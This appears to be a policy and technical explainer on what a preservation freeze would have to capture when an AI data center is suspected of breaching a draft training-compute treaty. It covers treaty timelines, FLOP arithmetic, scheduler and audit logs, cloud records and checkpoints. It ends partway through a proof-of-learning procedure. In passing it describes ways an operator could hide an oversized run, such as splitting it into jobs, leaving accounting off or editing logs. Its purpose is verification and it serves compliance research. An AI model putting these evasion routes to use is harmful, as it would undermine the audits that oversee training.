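# What a preservation freeze would have to capture at an AI data center

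## What is a preservation freeze, and what would its records have to prove?

A preservation freeze is an order to stop deleting or altering the records and equipment that bear on a suspected breach of a treaty. It takes effect when someone requests an inspection, before any inspector reaches the site. In the case considered here, the operator of an AI data center is suspected of training a larger AI model than the treaty permits. The records are those the data center produces in normal operation, such as logs of who used which machines, saved copies of models, power readings, network statistics, and equipment lists. A preservation freeze resembles a litigation hold, which requires a company that expects a lawsuit to suspend its routine destruction of documents.

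No treaty limiting AI training is in force, but there are a handful of proposals and a young research field on how to check compliance. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) drew on a database of 33 arms control treaties to ask what inspections an AI treaty would need if one existed. Claims about what an inspected state would be obliged to do therefore rest on draft texts, though engineering can support claims about what a record can prove.

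Inspections need records because an inspector can see only what the chips are doing during the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates on-site inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Chemical weapons inspectors can look for traces of past activity in wipes and soil samples, but a chip that spent last month on a forbidden model looks the same as one that spent it answering customers' questions. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues therefore expect that inspections will need chips with some form of activity log to catch unauthorized training.

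Purpose-built hardware might one day do that logging in a way both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats verified rules for data centers as possible within a few years, given serious effort. One such scheme starts with building and installing narrow-purpose verification devices. Until then, inspectors have only the records that operators keep for their own reasons and delete on their own schedule.

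### What happens in a training run

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers and takes thousands of AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which are often installed eight to a server.

In each cycle, every group of chips that shares a copy of the model takes a batch of training text, cut into word fragments (tokens), and computes the model's predictions. It compares the predictions with the text that follows and works out, for each weight, which small change would have reduced the error. The groups then pool these corrections, and an algorithm called the optimizer applies them to the weights. A large run repeats this cycle with fresh text many thousands of times over weeks.

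The pooling happens on the back-end network, a set of very fast links between the chips. In the usual synchronous design, no group can start the next cycle until the pooling is over, so the chips work and wait together, and the whole building's electricity demand rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector based on this rhythm, though so far they have tried it only on simulated facility power.

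A separate front-end network connects the servers to storage and to the outside. It carries training data in and checkpoints out. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model in training, from which the run can resume. Engineers save checkpoints periodically because machines in a large cluster break down, and a failure could otherwise erase weeks of work. A full checkpoint also holds the optimizer state, the running statistics the optimizer keeps for each weight. The site's link to the internet lies beyond the storage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats that link as a chokepoint where a verifier could gather evidence about a whole cluster at once. The job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, records who used which machines and when. Sensors in the chips, servers, and power and cooling equipment produce telemetry, a stream of time-stamped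 measurements.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The chips compute an answer to each request without changing the weights. They have no corrections to pool, so they send less data to one another than in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that training with 2025 methods needs much higher bandwidth than inference does. Inference also has no optimizer step. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which reports power measurements on a single Nvidia H200 chip, identifies that step as a particularly recognizable mark of training.

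### Three orders that people call a freeze

A "freeze" can be an order for the operator to keep its records, let nothing leave the site, or stop the jobs. An operator can fully comply with any one of these orders and still defeat the purpose of the other two.

The preservation freeze itself is the duty to keep records. To comply, someone has to find and switch off the routines that delete data, because data centers delete by default. Software periodically closes log files and discards the oldest, and training code deletes old checkpoints to save space. An operator who receives the order and does nothing will therefore breach it, sooner for some records than for others.

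An exit ban suits objects such as chips and storage drives, which are small, valuable and portable, because a guard at the gate can stop a van full of them. It does much less for data, which an operator can erase on site or send out by cable.

An activity halt stops the running jobs to keep a violation from growing, and it costs the operator money for every hour the chips stand idle. It can also destroy evidence, because the working memory of the chips and servers holds the current weights and the running programs, which are lost when the job ends or someone cuts the power. An inspector who wants this evidence needs the job to continue until somebody has copied the memory, or at least needs the operator to save a checkpoint first.

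Keeping records also has a political advantage that the other two orders lack, because an operator can keep a file without letting a rival read it. An article in War on the Rocks, a security-policy outlet, lists what a monitor might ask for to settle whether a run stayed below a limit: chip inventories, how the chips connect, utilization, network traffic and the workload itself. The same material could reveal how fast a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities do national-security work. That is a serious objection to disclosure but has far less force against preservation, since a log on a sealed drive in the operator's own building reveals nothing until the parties agree on who may open it. They may never agree, but they will have the option only if the log was kept.

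### Article X, and the duty it lacks

The fullest treaty text to test this against is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is presented as an illustration, not as the work of experts in international law. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a run's total measures its size) and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to police the ban.

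*Article X* of the draft covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site. Any party may request one based on credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the ISIA's analysts may also prompt one. The ISIA's Executive Council approves it by majority vote. The state hosting the site then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, the site may be put under surveillance, and officials from the ISIA or any party may inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

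So Article X contains a partial exit ban. It contains no duty to preserve records, and neither does any other article of the draft, though several come close:

- Under Article IV, a party that discovers a run above the limit must report it and halt it. That is an activity halt, with no accompanying duty to keep the logs. For smaller runs that parties have declared in advance, the ISIA may ask for checkpoints.
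- Under Article V, parties file a register of their chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They must provide timely access to "relevant facilities, transport hubs, and records", which helps only if the records still exist. They may not destroy AI chips without ISIA oversight. This is the nearest thing in the draft to a preservation duty, and it leaves out the storage drives, where most of the evidence would be.
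- Under Article VII, the ISIA may have operators declare their workloads, and may rerun some of them to check. Where verification cannot give enough assurance, the hardware must go dark. Switching it off would wipe the volatile evidence.

Article X also forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede national technical means (satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing). A lawyer might stretch that to cover deliberately wiping the logs, but it would hardly cover a cleanup script that runs every night anyway. Most procedures are left to annexes that were not fully worked out, and a sentence in an annex could prohibit routine deletion too.

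The gap matters more than the 24 hours suggest, because the real warning time is longer. The 24 hours start only when the ISIA calls for the inspection, after a vote in a 15-member council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the seats, so if one of them were accused, it would be present for the vote. A party that instead uses Article XI, on disputes, first notifies the accused state, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to answer it. The closely related draft by Scher and colleagues, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps the 24-hour rule but requires consensus in an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China, so neither could face a challenge inspection without having voted for it.

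This is why the freeze should be tied to the request and not to the approval. The drawback is that an accuser could impose a duty on a rival with only an allegation, though an order to keep files is a much lighter burden than a search. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry instead that states will not request inspections when they should. They write that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great-power patron, so they want anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically. The same trigger could start a freeze without any state having to make an accusation.

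The model for these provisions is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a slower timetable. Under Part X of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry. After they arrive, it has up to 36 hours to bring them to the perimeter (24 for a declared facility), and if the two sides disagree about where the perimeter runs, they may negotiate for another 72. The state must grant access within 108 hours of the team's arrival, or five days after learning the location if it received the minimum notice. It must start recording every vehicle that leaves no later than 12 hours after the team arrives. Once at the perimeter, the inspectors keep traffic logs, take photographs and video, and may inspect departing vehicles, though not people or their personal cars. These measures suit drums of chemicals,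 which are hard to get rid of without a truck. The rules for protecting secrets are the least suited to a data center, because they let the state shroud electronic equipment and log off computer systems to shield information unrelated to chemical weapons, and those computers are what data center inspectors would need to examine.

### The facts, and the arithmetic of size

If the preservation order worked and everything survived, inspectors would then have to establish that a training run took place, that it was training rather than inference, how large it was, when it ran, which model it produced, and who ordered it. Size needs the most explanation because no instrument measures it directly.

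*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, distinguishes limits on total computation, in FLOP, from limits on processing speed, in FLOP per second. The choice decides which records matter. Speed is a property of the installed hardware, and an inspector with an accurate equipment list can check it on any day. A total needs history. The drafts discussed above limit totals for training, so the inspector has to reconstruct the past, and there are two ways to do it. One starts from the machines:

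FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is what the manufacturer's specification promises, and utilization is the fraction of it that the run really achieved. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for each other, or for repairs. The other way starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter per token. Passing a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, the count includes only the active ones.

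Take an invented case, which will serve as the standard example from here on. A cluster has 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. (The book-site draft defines the H100 at 990 trillion, which is close enough.) They run for 30 days at 40% utilization. A GPU-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, so the run takes 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million GPU-hours. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, and

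10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

From the other side, a dense model of 200 billion parameters that trains on 8.6 trillion tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two agree because the example was built that way.

Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, so the example would have been a frontier run then. By 2026 it is at least an order of magnitude below the frontier, because the largest clusters now have hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them faster than the H100. It is still ten times over the limit of 10^24 FLOP in both drafts. At 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the cluster would cross that limit after about 69 hours. With 100,000 of the same chips, it would cross after about seven hours, so an operator could begin and complete a violation within the 24 hours that Article X allows before access.

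Utilization is the uncertain number in the first formula. At 30% to 50% utilization, the example comes to between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That range doesn't change the conclusion here, since even 4% utilization would bring the month's total to the limit, but it could decide a case near a threshold. Scher and colleagues write that a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s would take around one week. This assumes the chips run at nearly full speed in the 16-bit number format, or at about half speed in an 8-bit format that doubles the peak. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same run takes 18 days. An inspector who knows the chips and the dates but not the number format may therefore be off by a factor of two, even if no one has tried to deceive him.

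It helps to have both formulas because they draw on different records. The first uses equipment lists, scheduler logs and telemetry. The second uses a checkpoint, which shows the number of parameters, and whatever the training software recorded about tokens. Suppose the first formula gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but the operator produces a model and a token count that account for only 3 × 10^24. Either utilization was only 12%, or the operator has not shown all of the training.

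An innocent operator can use the same arithmetic to clear itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work lists logging for later audit among the basic options, along with rerunning a fraction of the declared jobs on hardware that both sides trust.

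In the example cluster, 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilization, so the operator would have to account for more than 90% of the month's GPU-hours. A suspicious verifier, who assumes that a hidden job could run at full peak speed, would tolerate only about 280,000 unexplained GPU-hours, or 28 hours of the whole cluster. A preservation freeze therefore also protects honest operators, because one missing a day and a half of logs could not clear itself by this method, even if the cause was innocent.

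### The facts that arithmetic cannot settle

Whether a run was legal can depend on dates. A run that ended before the treaty took effect does not violate it. Under the book-site draft, the date of the starting model also matters, because any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes the example cluster about a day and a half, could therefore be allowed with advance notice if it trains a new model but forbidden if it continues training a pre-treaty one.

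Inspectors also need to know which model came out because a long run is rarely a single job in the scheduler's records. After a breakdown, the software restarts from the last checkpoint, often as a new job with a new number. If the example run were split into eleven equal jobs, none would exceed 10^24 FLOP. An inspector can link the jobs through the model, since each job starts from the weights that the previous one saved. Without the checkpoints, or at least a record of which file each job loaded, the inspector would see eleven jobs that each look legal and could only suspect that they were one run.

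Most of the proposals depend on whether the chips were training or doing inference, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many of them implicitly rely on somebody being able to tell the difference. Reinforcement learning is starting to make the two harder to tell apart in practice. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the training run.

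The book-site draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and it lists reinforcement learning as an example. The inspector therefore has to determine whether the weights changed, and signs of heavy inference do not clear an operator. Heavy inference does complicate the second formula, because a token that the model only generates requires about 2 operations per parameter instead of 6, and the draft does not specify whether those operations count towards the total.

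Computer records can only partly establish who ordered the run. A scheduler log identifies an account, but the account may belong to a cloud customer, a contractor or a shared service, and somebody has to connect it to a person and a decision. Under Article IV a state may neither conduct a forbidden run nor permit one on its territory, so it may be in breach whether or not it ordered the run. Before choosing a response, though, the other parties would want to know whether the government paid for the run or learned of a tenant's secret project and shut it down.

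The evidence for all six facts comes from the operator under suspicion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that today's GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualize the chips. A single log proves little against such an operator, but records from several separate systems prove much more, because the operator would have to falsify them all consistently. A freeze therefore has to cover the records needed for cross-checks as well as the obvious files.

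| Fact to prove | Most direct records | Cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| A run took place | Scheduler logs, checkpoints | Power telemetry, back-end network counters |
| Its size | Hardware inventory with scheduler logs; parameter count from a checkpoint with token counts from training logs | Energy use, chip utilization telemetry |
| Its dates | Scheduler logs, checkpoint timestamps | Power and cooling telemetry, flow records (summaries of network traffic) |
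| Training or inference | Successive checkpoints with changed weights, optimizer state | Power rhythm, back-end traffic |
| Which model | Checkpoints, records of which file each job loaded | Flow records of large transfers to storage or off the site |
| Who ordered it | Account names in scheduler logs | Login records, approvals, billing, interviews |

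## What do scheduler logs and other software records show?

Many AI clusters use Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, or Kubernetes, which engineers first built to run web services, to schedule jobs. The description of their records below is based mostly on their public manuals. The records also depend a good deal on how each operator has set up the software, which the manuals don't cover.

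### One job in Slurm

An engineer who wants to train a model writes a batch script, a short file that requests machines and lists the commands to run, and submits it to Slurm. Slurm gives the job a number, records the time and puts the job in a queue. When enough servers (called nodes in Slurm) are free, it assigns them to the job and starts the script. It reports the start, and later the end, to a second program, which writes both into an ordinary MySQL or MariaDB database, the record an inspector would most want.

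The manual page for Slurm's *sacct*, the command that reads these records, lists more than a hundred fields, of which about ten matter here. The values below are invented and belong to the third of the eleven equal jobs into which the standard example run might be split.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48211 | Number that Slurm gave the job |
| User | jhall | Login name of the person or program that submitted it |
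| Account | lang-dev | Project or budget the job ran under |
| JobName | test-7 | Whatever the user typed |
| Submit | 2 March, 05:52 | Time of submission |
| Start | 2 March, 06:00 | Time the job began to run |
| End | 4 March, 23:27 | Time it stopped |
| NodeList | gpu[0001-1250] | The servers it ran on |
| AllocTRES | node=1250, gres/gpu=10000 | Resources allocated, here 10,000 GPUs |
| State | NODE_FAIL | A server broke down and ended the job |
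| StdOut | /runs/test-7/out.log | Where the program's printed output went |

The job ran for 65.45 hours, so it used

10,000 × 65.45 = 654,500 GPU-hours.

At the 40% utilization assumed for the example, that comes to

654,500 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP,

just under the limit of 10^24 in the draft treaties. The 40% appears nowhere in the record. At anything above about 42%, this one job would have broken the limit by itself.

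The State field shows whether a job finished, crashed, lost a server, ran out of time or was cancelled. For a cancelled job, Slurm can also show the ID of the user who cancelled it. If someone stopped a job on 10,000 chips an hour after the inspection request, the operator would need to explain why.

An inspector has to be careful about how the operator queries the database. After a breakdown, Slurm can put a job back in the queue under its old number. A query for that number then returns only the latest attempt unless it includes the option to show duplicates. If the example run had restarted ten times, the standard query would show a single job with one eleventh of the GPU-hours. By default, the command also covers only the current day and the current cluster, and it shows ordinary users only their own jobs. Because an accurate printout can omit nearly all the records, the freeze should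 cover the whole database rather than a report drawn from it.

### What Slurm keeps only if the operator asks

All this assumes that the operator has switched accounting on. In a fresh installation the setting is blank, which means that Slurm keeps no accounting records, according to its configuration manual. An operator that shares its chips among many teams has good reason to switch accounting on, because it needs the figures to divide the costs among them. But an operator can also use the database only to enforce limits on users and store nothing about their jobs. Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits* suggests this option for sites that "don't really care about utilization". An empty job table is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. A freeze can't recover records that the software never made, so a treaty meant to preserve job records has to prescribe the settings in advance.

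The default list of tracked resources also omits GPUs. Unless the operator has added them, the record of job 48211 would show 1,250 nodes and no GPUs, and the inspector would have to get the number of chips per server, eight, from the hardware inventory. That works when a job occupies whole servers, as large training runs do. Adding GPUs to the list also adds a field for GPU utilization, which is easy to misread. Utilization figures usually give the share of time a chip was doing any work, so a chip can show 100% while running at 40% of its peak speed.

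The batch script and the environment variables (settings the job inherits from the user's session) can reveal much more about a job's purpose. The script may name the training program, the file that describes the model, and the checkpoint to load, which would link job 48211 to the job before it. Slurm stores the script and the variables only if the operator sets a separate flag for each. Without the flags, the database still holds the command that submitted the job, perhaps "sbatch run.sh", but the user can rewrite or delete run.sh the next day. Honest operators may leave the environment flag off because the variables often contain passwords.

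Slurm can also write a simpler record of each finished job to a text file, with the job's name, user, servers, times and exit status. According to its documentation, this file is probably redundant at a site that has full accounting. The redundancy is useful to an inspector because the two records should agree. A mismatch may still have an innocent cause. If the database is out of service for long enough, the queue of records waiting to enter it fills up and Slurm starts to drop them.

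### The same job in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, an engineer describes the work in an object called a Job. It specifies a container image (a package holding the program and the software it depends on), the command to run and the resources each copy needs. Kubernetes then starts the copies, called pods, on suitable servers. An example in the Kubernetes documentation calculates pi to 2,000 places, and its Job object lists the name, image, command and start time. The resources entry is empty, which Kubernetes allows, though a job that uses GPUs normally has to request GPUs there.

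The training job above would appear as 1,250 pods with eight GPUs each. Over 65.45 hours, they would use the same 654,500 GPU-hours, if the recorded start time is right. But Kubernetes' *job v1* reference notes that the start time resets whenever somebody resumes a suspended Job. If an engineer paused this one after 60 hours and then let it finish, subtracting the start time from the end time would give 5.45 hours and only 54,500 GPU-hours. The pods have their own start times, but Kubernetes deletes a Job's running pods when it suspends the Job.

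Kubernetes also has no accounting database like Slurm's. The Job object is the record, and it remains until someone deletes it or the timer described in Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* runs out. Kubernetes issues brief notices, called events, when it places a pod on a server or stops a container. These can help date a run, but they are short-lived.

The audit log is the closest thing to a history. It records requests to the control program, along with each request's ID and the address it was sent to.

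Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* lists all the fields. Kubernetes records nothing in the log unless the operator supplies a policy file, which assigns each kind of request one of four levels. "None" skips the request; "Metadata" keeps the user, time, object and action; "Request" adds the content of the request; and "RequestResponse" adds the reply. At the Metadata level, an inspector would learn that jhall created a Job at 05:52. The inspector would need at least the Request level to see the number of GPUs and the container image, which are in the request's content.

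On a managed service, the provider may set the audit policy instead of the customer. Google does this for its own version of Kubernetes, and customers configure data access logs separately, according to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*. No audit level records what happens inside a container. If an engineer opens a command line in a running container and starts training by hand, the log shows the session but not the commands typed in it, according to GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples*.

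### What the training software leaves behind

Schedulers record which chips a job used and for how long. The training program's output gives more information about what the chips computed. No standard governs this output, but training programs commonly print a line every few steps with the step number, the speed and the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors that falls as training proceeds. Slurm's database holds only the path to the file containing this output. In Kubernetes, engineers read the output from the pods, and it can be lost when the pods are deleted unless another system has copied it.

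Suppose the output of job 48211 begins at step 97,700 and ends at step 146,600, with 16 million tokens in each step. The job then processed about 7.8 × 10^11 tokens. For the example's model of 200 billion parameters, that means

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^11) ≈ 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP,

which matches the scheduler's figure without anyone having to assume a utilization. The starting step is even more useful. A job that begins at step 97,700 continues an earlier one, and by step 146,600 the run as a whole had used about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the limit. So one text file can expose a run that looks like a series of legal jobs in the scheduler's records. It is also about the easiest record to forge, since a text editor is enough.

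Engineers usually follow a run through an experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which collects and plots these numbers. Trackers often also store the run's configuration, including the number and width of the model's layers, from which an inspector can estimate the parameter count without a checkpoint. Some operators host the tracker themselves, while others send the data to the tracker company's servers. A copy on the company's servers survives if someone wipes every disk at the site, but a freeze that covers only the site would miss it, and the account's owner could still delete it over the internet.

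The code repository can show which program a job ran, if the script or the tracker recorded the version. Git, the usual software for this, identifies each version by a fingerprint calculated from its content and history, so altering an old version changes its identifier. Container images have fingerprints too, but jobs often refer to an image by a label, which the image's owner can later move to a different image. A dataset manifest lists the training files, often with token counts. The manifest alone does not give the token figure for the size formula, because a run may stop early or go through some files several times.

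### Two halves of a cloud record

An operator that trains its own model in its own building holds nearly all of these records. When a customer rents the chips, different parties hold the records, typically as follows.

| Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|
| Usage and payment records | Provider; the customer has the invoices |
| Cloud audit log (who created, changed or deleted machines and storage) | Provider, with a copy the customer can export |
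| Slurm or Kubernetes records | Customer, or partly the provider in a managed service |
| Training output, batch scripts, manifests | Customer |
| Experiment tracker, code repository | Customer, or an outside company that hosts them |

The provider's records are good evidence of a job's size and the customer's identity. For job 48211, the bill would show about 81,800 hours of eight-GPU servers, and the provider and customer both had a financial reason to check it. But a customer that reserves a whole cluster for a year pays the same whether the chips are running or idle, so its bill shows only how much computing it could have used.

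*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud providers to report certain large training runs by foreign customers, along with the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The Trump administration later revoked one of the executive orders behind the rule.

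The other half of the records shows what the customer did with the chips, and the provider may be unable to read it. Lu explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google secure the infrastructure and leave customers responsible for their own applications and data. Customers can keep their own encryption keys, and they can use confidential computing, which isolates data from the provider even while the hardware is processing it. A provider can preserve an encrypted drive that it cannot read, but the drive is useless if the customer deletes the key. A freeze therefore has to cover keys as well as files, and the customer needs a separate order, possibly from another country's authorities. Lu also argues that the US government may require reports of processing power and training time, but that forced access to encrypted customer data could be an unconstitutional search.

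### Where these records fall short

A scheduler records only the work that someone submits through it. An administrator could take 1,250 servers out of the pool, supposedly for repairs, then log in and start training directly. Slurm's job records would show nearly three days without jobs on those servers, but that would not prove that training took place, because servers also sit idle during real repairs. Even when a job does go through the scheduler, its record doesn't show what the chips did. Slurm has no field that separates training from inference, and a user can name a training job "chat-server-2".

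How far to trust a field depends on who could have falsified it. Users choose the job name and the comment, while the software fills in the times, the servers and the login. A tenant or a rogue employee can therefore disguise the purpose of a run much more easily than its size. The operator's administrators can use a Slurm command to change comments after a job has ended, and anyone with the password to the underlying database could rewrite the other fields. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that network taps capture evidence of each workload and that the verifier immediately receive signed fingerprints of that evidence, so the operator could keep the content secret but not change it later.

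### What a purpose-built record would contain

Operators keep ordinary logs to allocate machines and find faults. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a database designed for outside scrutiny. It would account for all the GPU-hours a company uses, with an entry for each workload, so that the company can show how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. Checking whether one run broke a treaty limit is a different task, but it requires much of the same evidence.

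| Field | Proposed content | Nearest ordinary record |
|---|---|---|
| Workload type | R&D, external inference (for customers), internal inference or monitoring | None, beyond a job name |
| GPU-hours | Total for the workload | Slurm's allocation and times |
| User | Owner of an R&D or monitoring job; for inference, the access key or login used | Slurm's user field; logs of the inference service |
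| GPU type | Chip model, such as H100 | Hardware inventory, sometimes Slurm |
| Time window | When the workload ran | Start and end times |
| Model | The model used, for inference and monitoring | Logs of the inference service |
| Data | Code and datasets for R&D; tokens for the rest | Repository, manifest, service logs |
| Transcript | The text processed, except where the company has promised a customer not to retain it | Logs of the inference service |
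| Feeds into training? | For inference, whether the output goes into training | Usually none |
| Other links | For R&D, the jobs and AI agents it started and the agent that started it; for internal inference, the R&D jobs it launched; for monitoring, the workloads it watched | Scattered or none |

One of Dean and Larsen's sample R&D entries lists a named owner, 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, a program called train.py and a dataset called web-mix-v9. An inspector could get most of that from a well-configured Slurm cluster and its code repository. The main new information is in the field that records whether inference feeds into training. Dean and Larsen count generating answers for reinforcement learning as internal inference, but ordinary logs might list that work as a separate service with no visible connection to the model it was training. The links to AI agents would help identify who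 ordered a run, since a login name may otherwise lead only to a piece of software.

The database would also have to account for idle capacity. A scheduler has nothing to record when nobody submits a job, but Dean and Larsen ask companies to estimate their idle chips, including spares, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Their sample disclosure puts idle capacity at 7%. For the example cluster, 7% of a month is 504,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the 280,000 that a suspicious verifier could leave unexplained, so the company would need separate evidence that the chips were idle. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, accordingly wants auditors to look for hidden computing as well as check the declared workloads. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks or so, which would give a later inspector dated figures that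 the company could not quietly revise.

The list of fields has two gaps for a treaty inspection. First, it has no column for the site or the servers, which Slurm routinely records, so an inspector at one building could not tell which entries belonged there. Second, an R&D entry does not identify the model the job started from or the one it produced. The links between jobs would connect the eleven parts of the example run if a program had launched each part, but perhaps not if an engineer had restarted the run by hand. Adding fingerprints of the checkpoints each job loaded and saved would close the second gap, as long as the checkpoints still existed for comparison.

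## What do checkpoints show, and how long do they last?

A checkpoint is a piece of the training run itself, so an inspector who has one can load the model, count its parameters and measure how well it predicts text without relying on what the operator recorded in the scheduler log. But checkpoints take up far more space than logs, so training programs often delete them within hours or days.

### What a full checkpoint holds

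Besides the weights and the optimizer state, a full checkpoint holds the step counter, the learning rate (how far each correction may move the weights), the state of the random number generators, and the position in the training data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that leaving out any of these can change the rest of the run, even if the weights look plausible.

The saved position in the data takes up very little space but is very useful to an inspector. In the run that *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes, it includes how many documents the run has used from each source and how many times it has gone through that source. Together with the data itself, such a record gives the token count that the size formula needs.

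Nearly all the bytes belong to the weights and the optimizer state. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two numbers for each weight, a running average of recent corrections and a running average of their squares. The chips typically compute with 16-bit weights, but the software also keeps a 32-bit copy so that small corrections don't vanish in rounding. For each parameter, that makes

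2 (working weight) + 4 (exact copy) + 4 (average) + 4 (average square) = 14 bytes.

The example model of 200 billion parameters therefore needs

(2 × 10^11) × 14 = 2.8 × 10^12 bytes, or 2.8 terabytes (TB).

For BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience project trained in 2022, the formula gives a full checkpoint of 2.5 TB, close to the 2.3 TB that BigScience reported. Other choices of precision change the figure a good deal.

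| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, 8-bit | 1 | 0.2 TB |
| Weights only, 16-bit | 2 | 0.4 TB |
| Full, with both Adam averages in 8 bits | 8 | 1.6 TB |
| Full, with both Adam averages in 16 bits | 10 | 2.0 TB |
| Full, without the 16-bit weights, which software can recreate from the exact copy | 12 | 2.4 TB |
| Full, as derived above | 14 | 2.8 TB |
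| Full, plus the current step's corrections in 32 bits | 18 | 3.6 TB |

A server that answers customers' questions needs only the model's weights, so a file seven times the size of the weights suggests that someone was training the model and wanted to be able to resume.

File size is a poor guide to computation, though, if the model activates only some of its parameters for each token, because the file holds all of them while the FLOP formula includes only the active ones. If the example model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token, its checkpoint would still take up 2.8 TB, but training it on the same text would need a tenth of the computation. The inspector therefore has to read the model's design from the configuration that accompanies the weights.

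A checkpoint of this size is usually split into many files. If each of the 10,000 chips saves an equal slice, the checkpoint consists of 10,000 pieces of 280 megabytes each. An order that misses a few of the drives could leave the inspectors with a model that nobody can load.

### What one checkpoint proves, and what a series adds

A single checkpoint proves that a model with a certain design and certain abilities exists, but not that anyone trained it at this site, because the operator could have copied the file from elsewhere. The operator could also easily change the file dates and the step counter. The optimizer state is harder to fake, but it mostly reflects recent training. With common settings, its average of the corrections covers roughly the last ten steps, and its average of their squares roughly the last 20 to 1,000. The example run takes about 750 steps an hour, so these averages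 hold little information about training more than an hour or two before the save.

Suppose the inspector also has the checkpoint from an hour later, and the counter has gone from 146,000 to 146,747. At 16 million tokens a step, the model has processed about 12 billion tokens in between, which takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^10) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The whole cluster does about that much in an hour at 40% utilization. If the two files were dated three hours apart, the operator would have to explain what the chips did in the other two hours.

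A series of checkpoints is also much harder to fake than a single checkpoint. Weights change gradually during a real training run, so each checkpoint is fairly close to the one before it. An operator who wants to invent a history for a finished model has to fabricate every intermediate checkpoint and make each one look like the result of training on the text the operator claims to have used.

But a series of checkpoints that starts partway through a run doesn't show how the run began. The operator could say that it started from a model that predates the treaty, or that most of the earlier steps happened in another country. So inspectors need to know where the starting weights came from. If the run started from random weights, a record of the random seed and the program that used it may be enough, because anyone can use them to generate the same weights. If it started from an existing model,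 inspectors need the file it loaded.

### Testing a series by re-running part of it

Proof-of-learning, which checks a training run by repeating parts of it, comes from research on ownership disputes. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted it to treaties. In his proposal, each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory and records a fingerprint of them. The operator must keep a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. An inspector who finds a fingerprint on a chip can then demand the transcript that led to it.

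Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier checks samples:

1. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
2. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and trains on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps.
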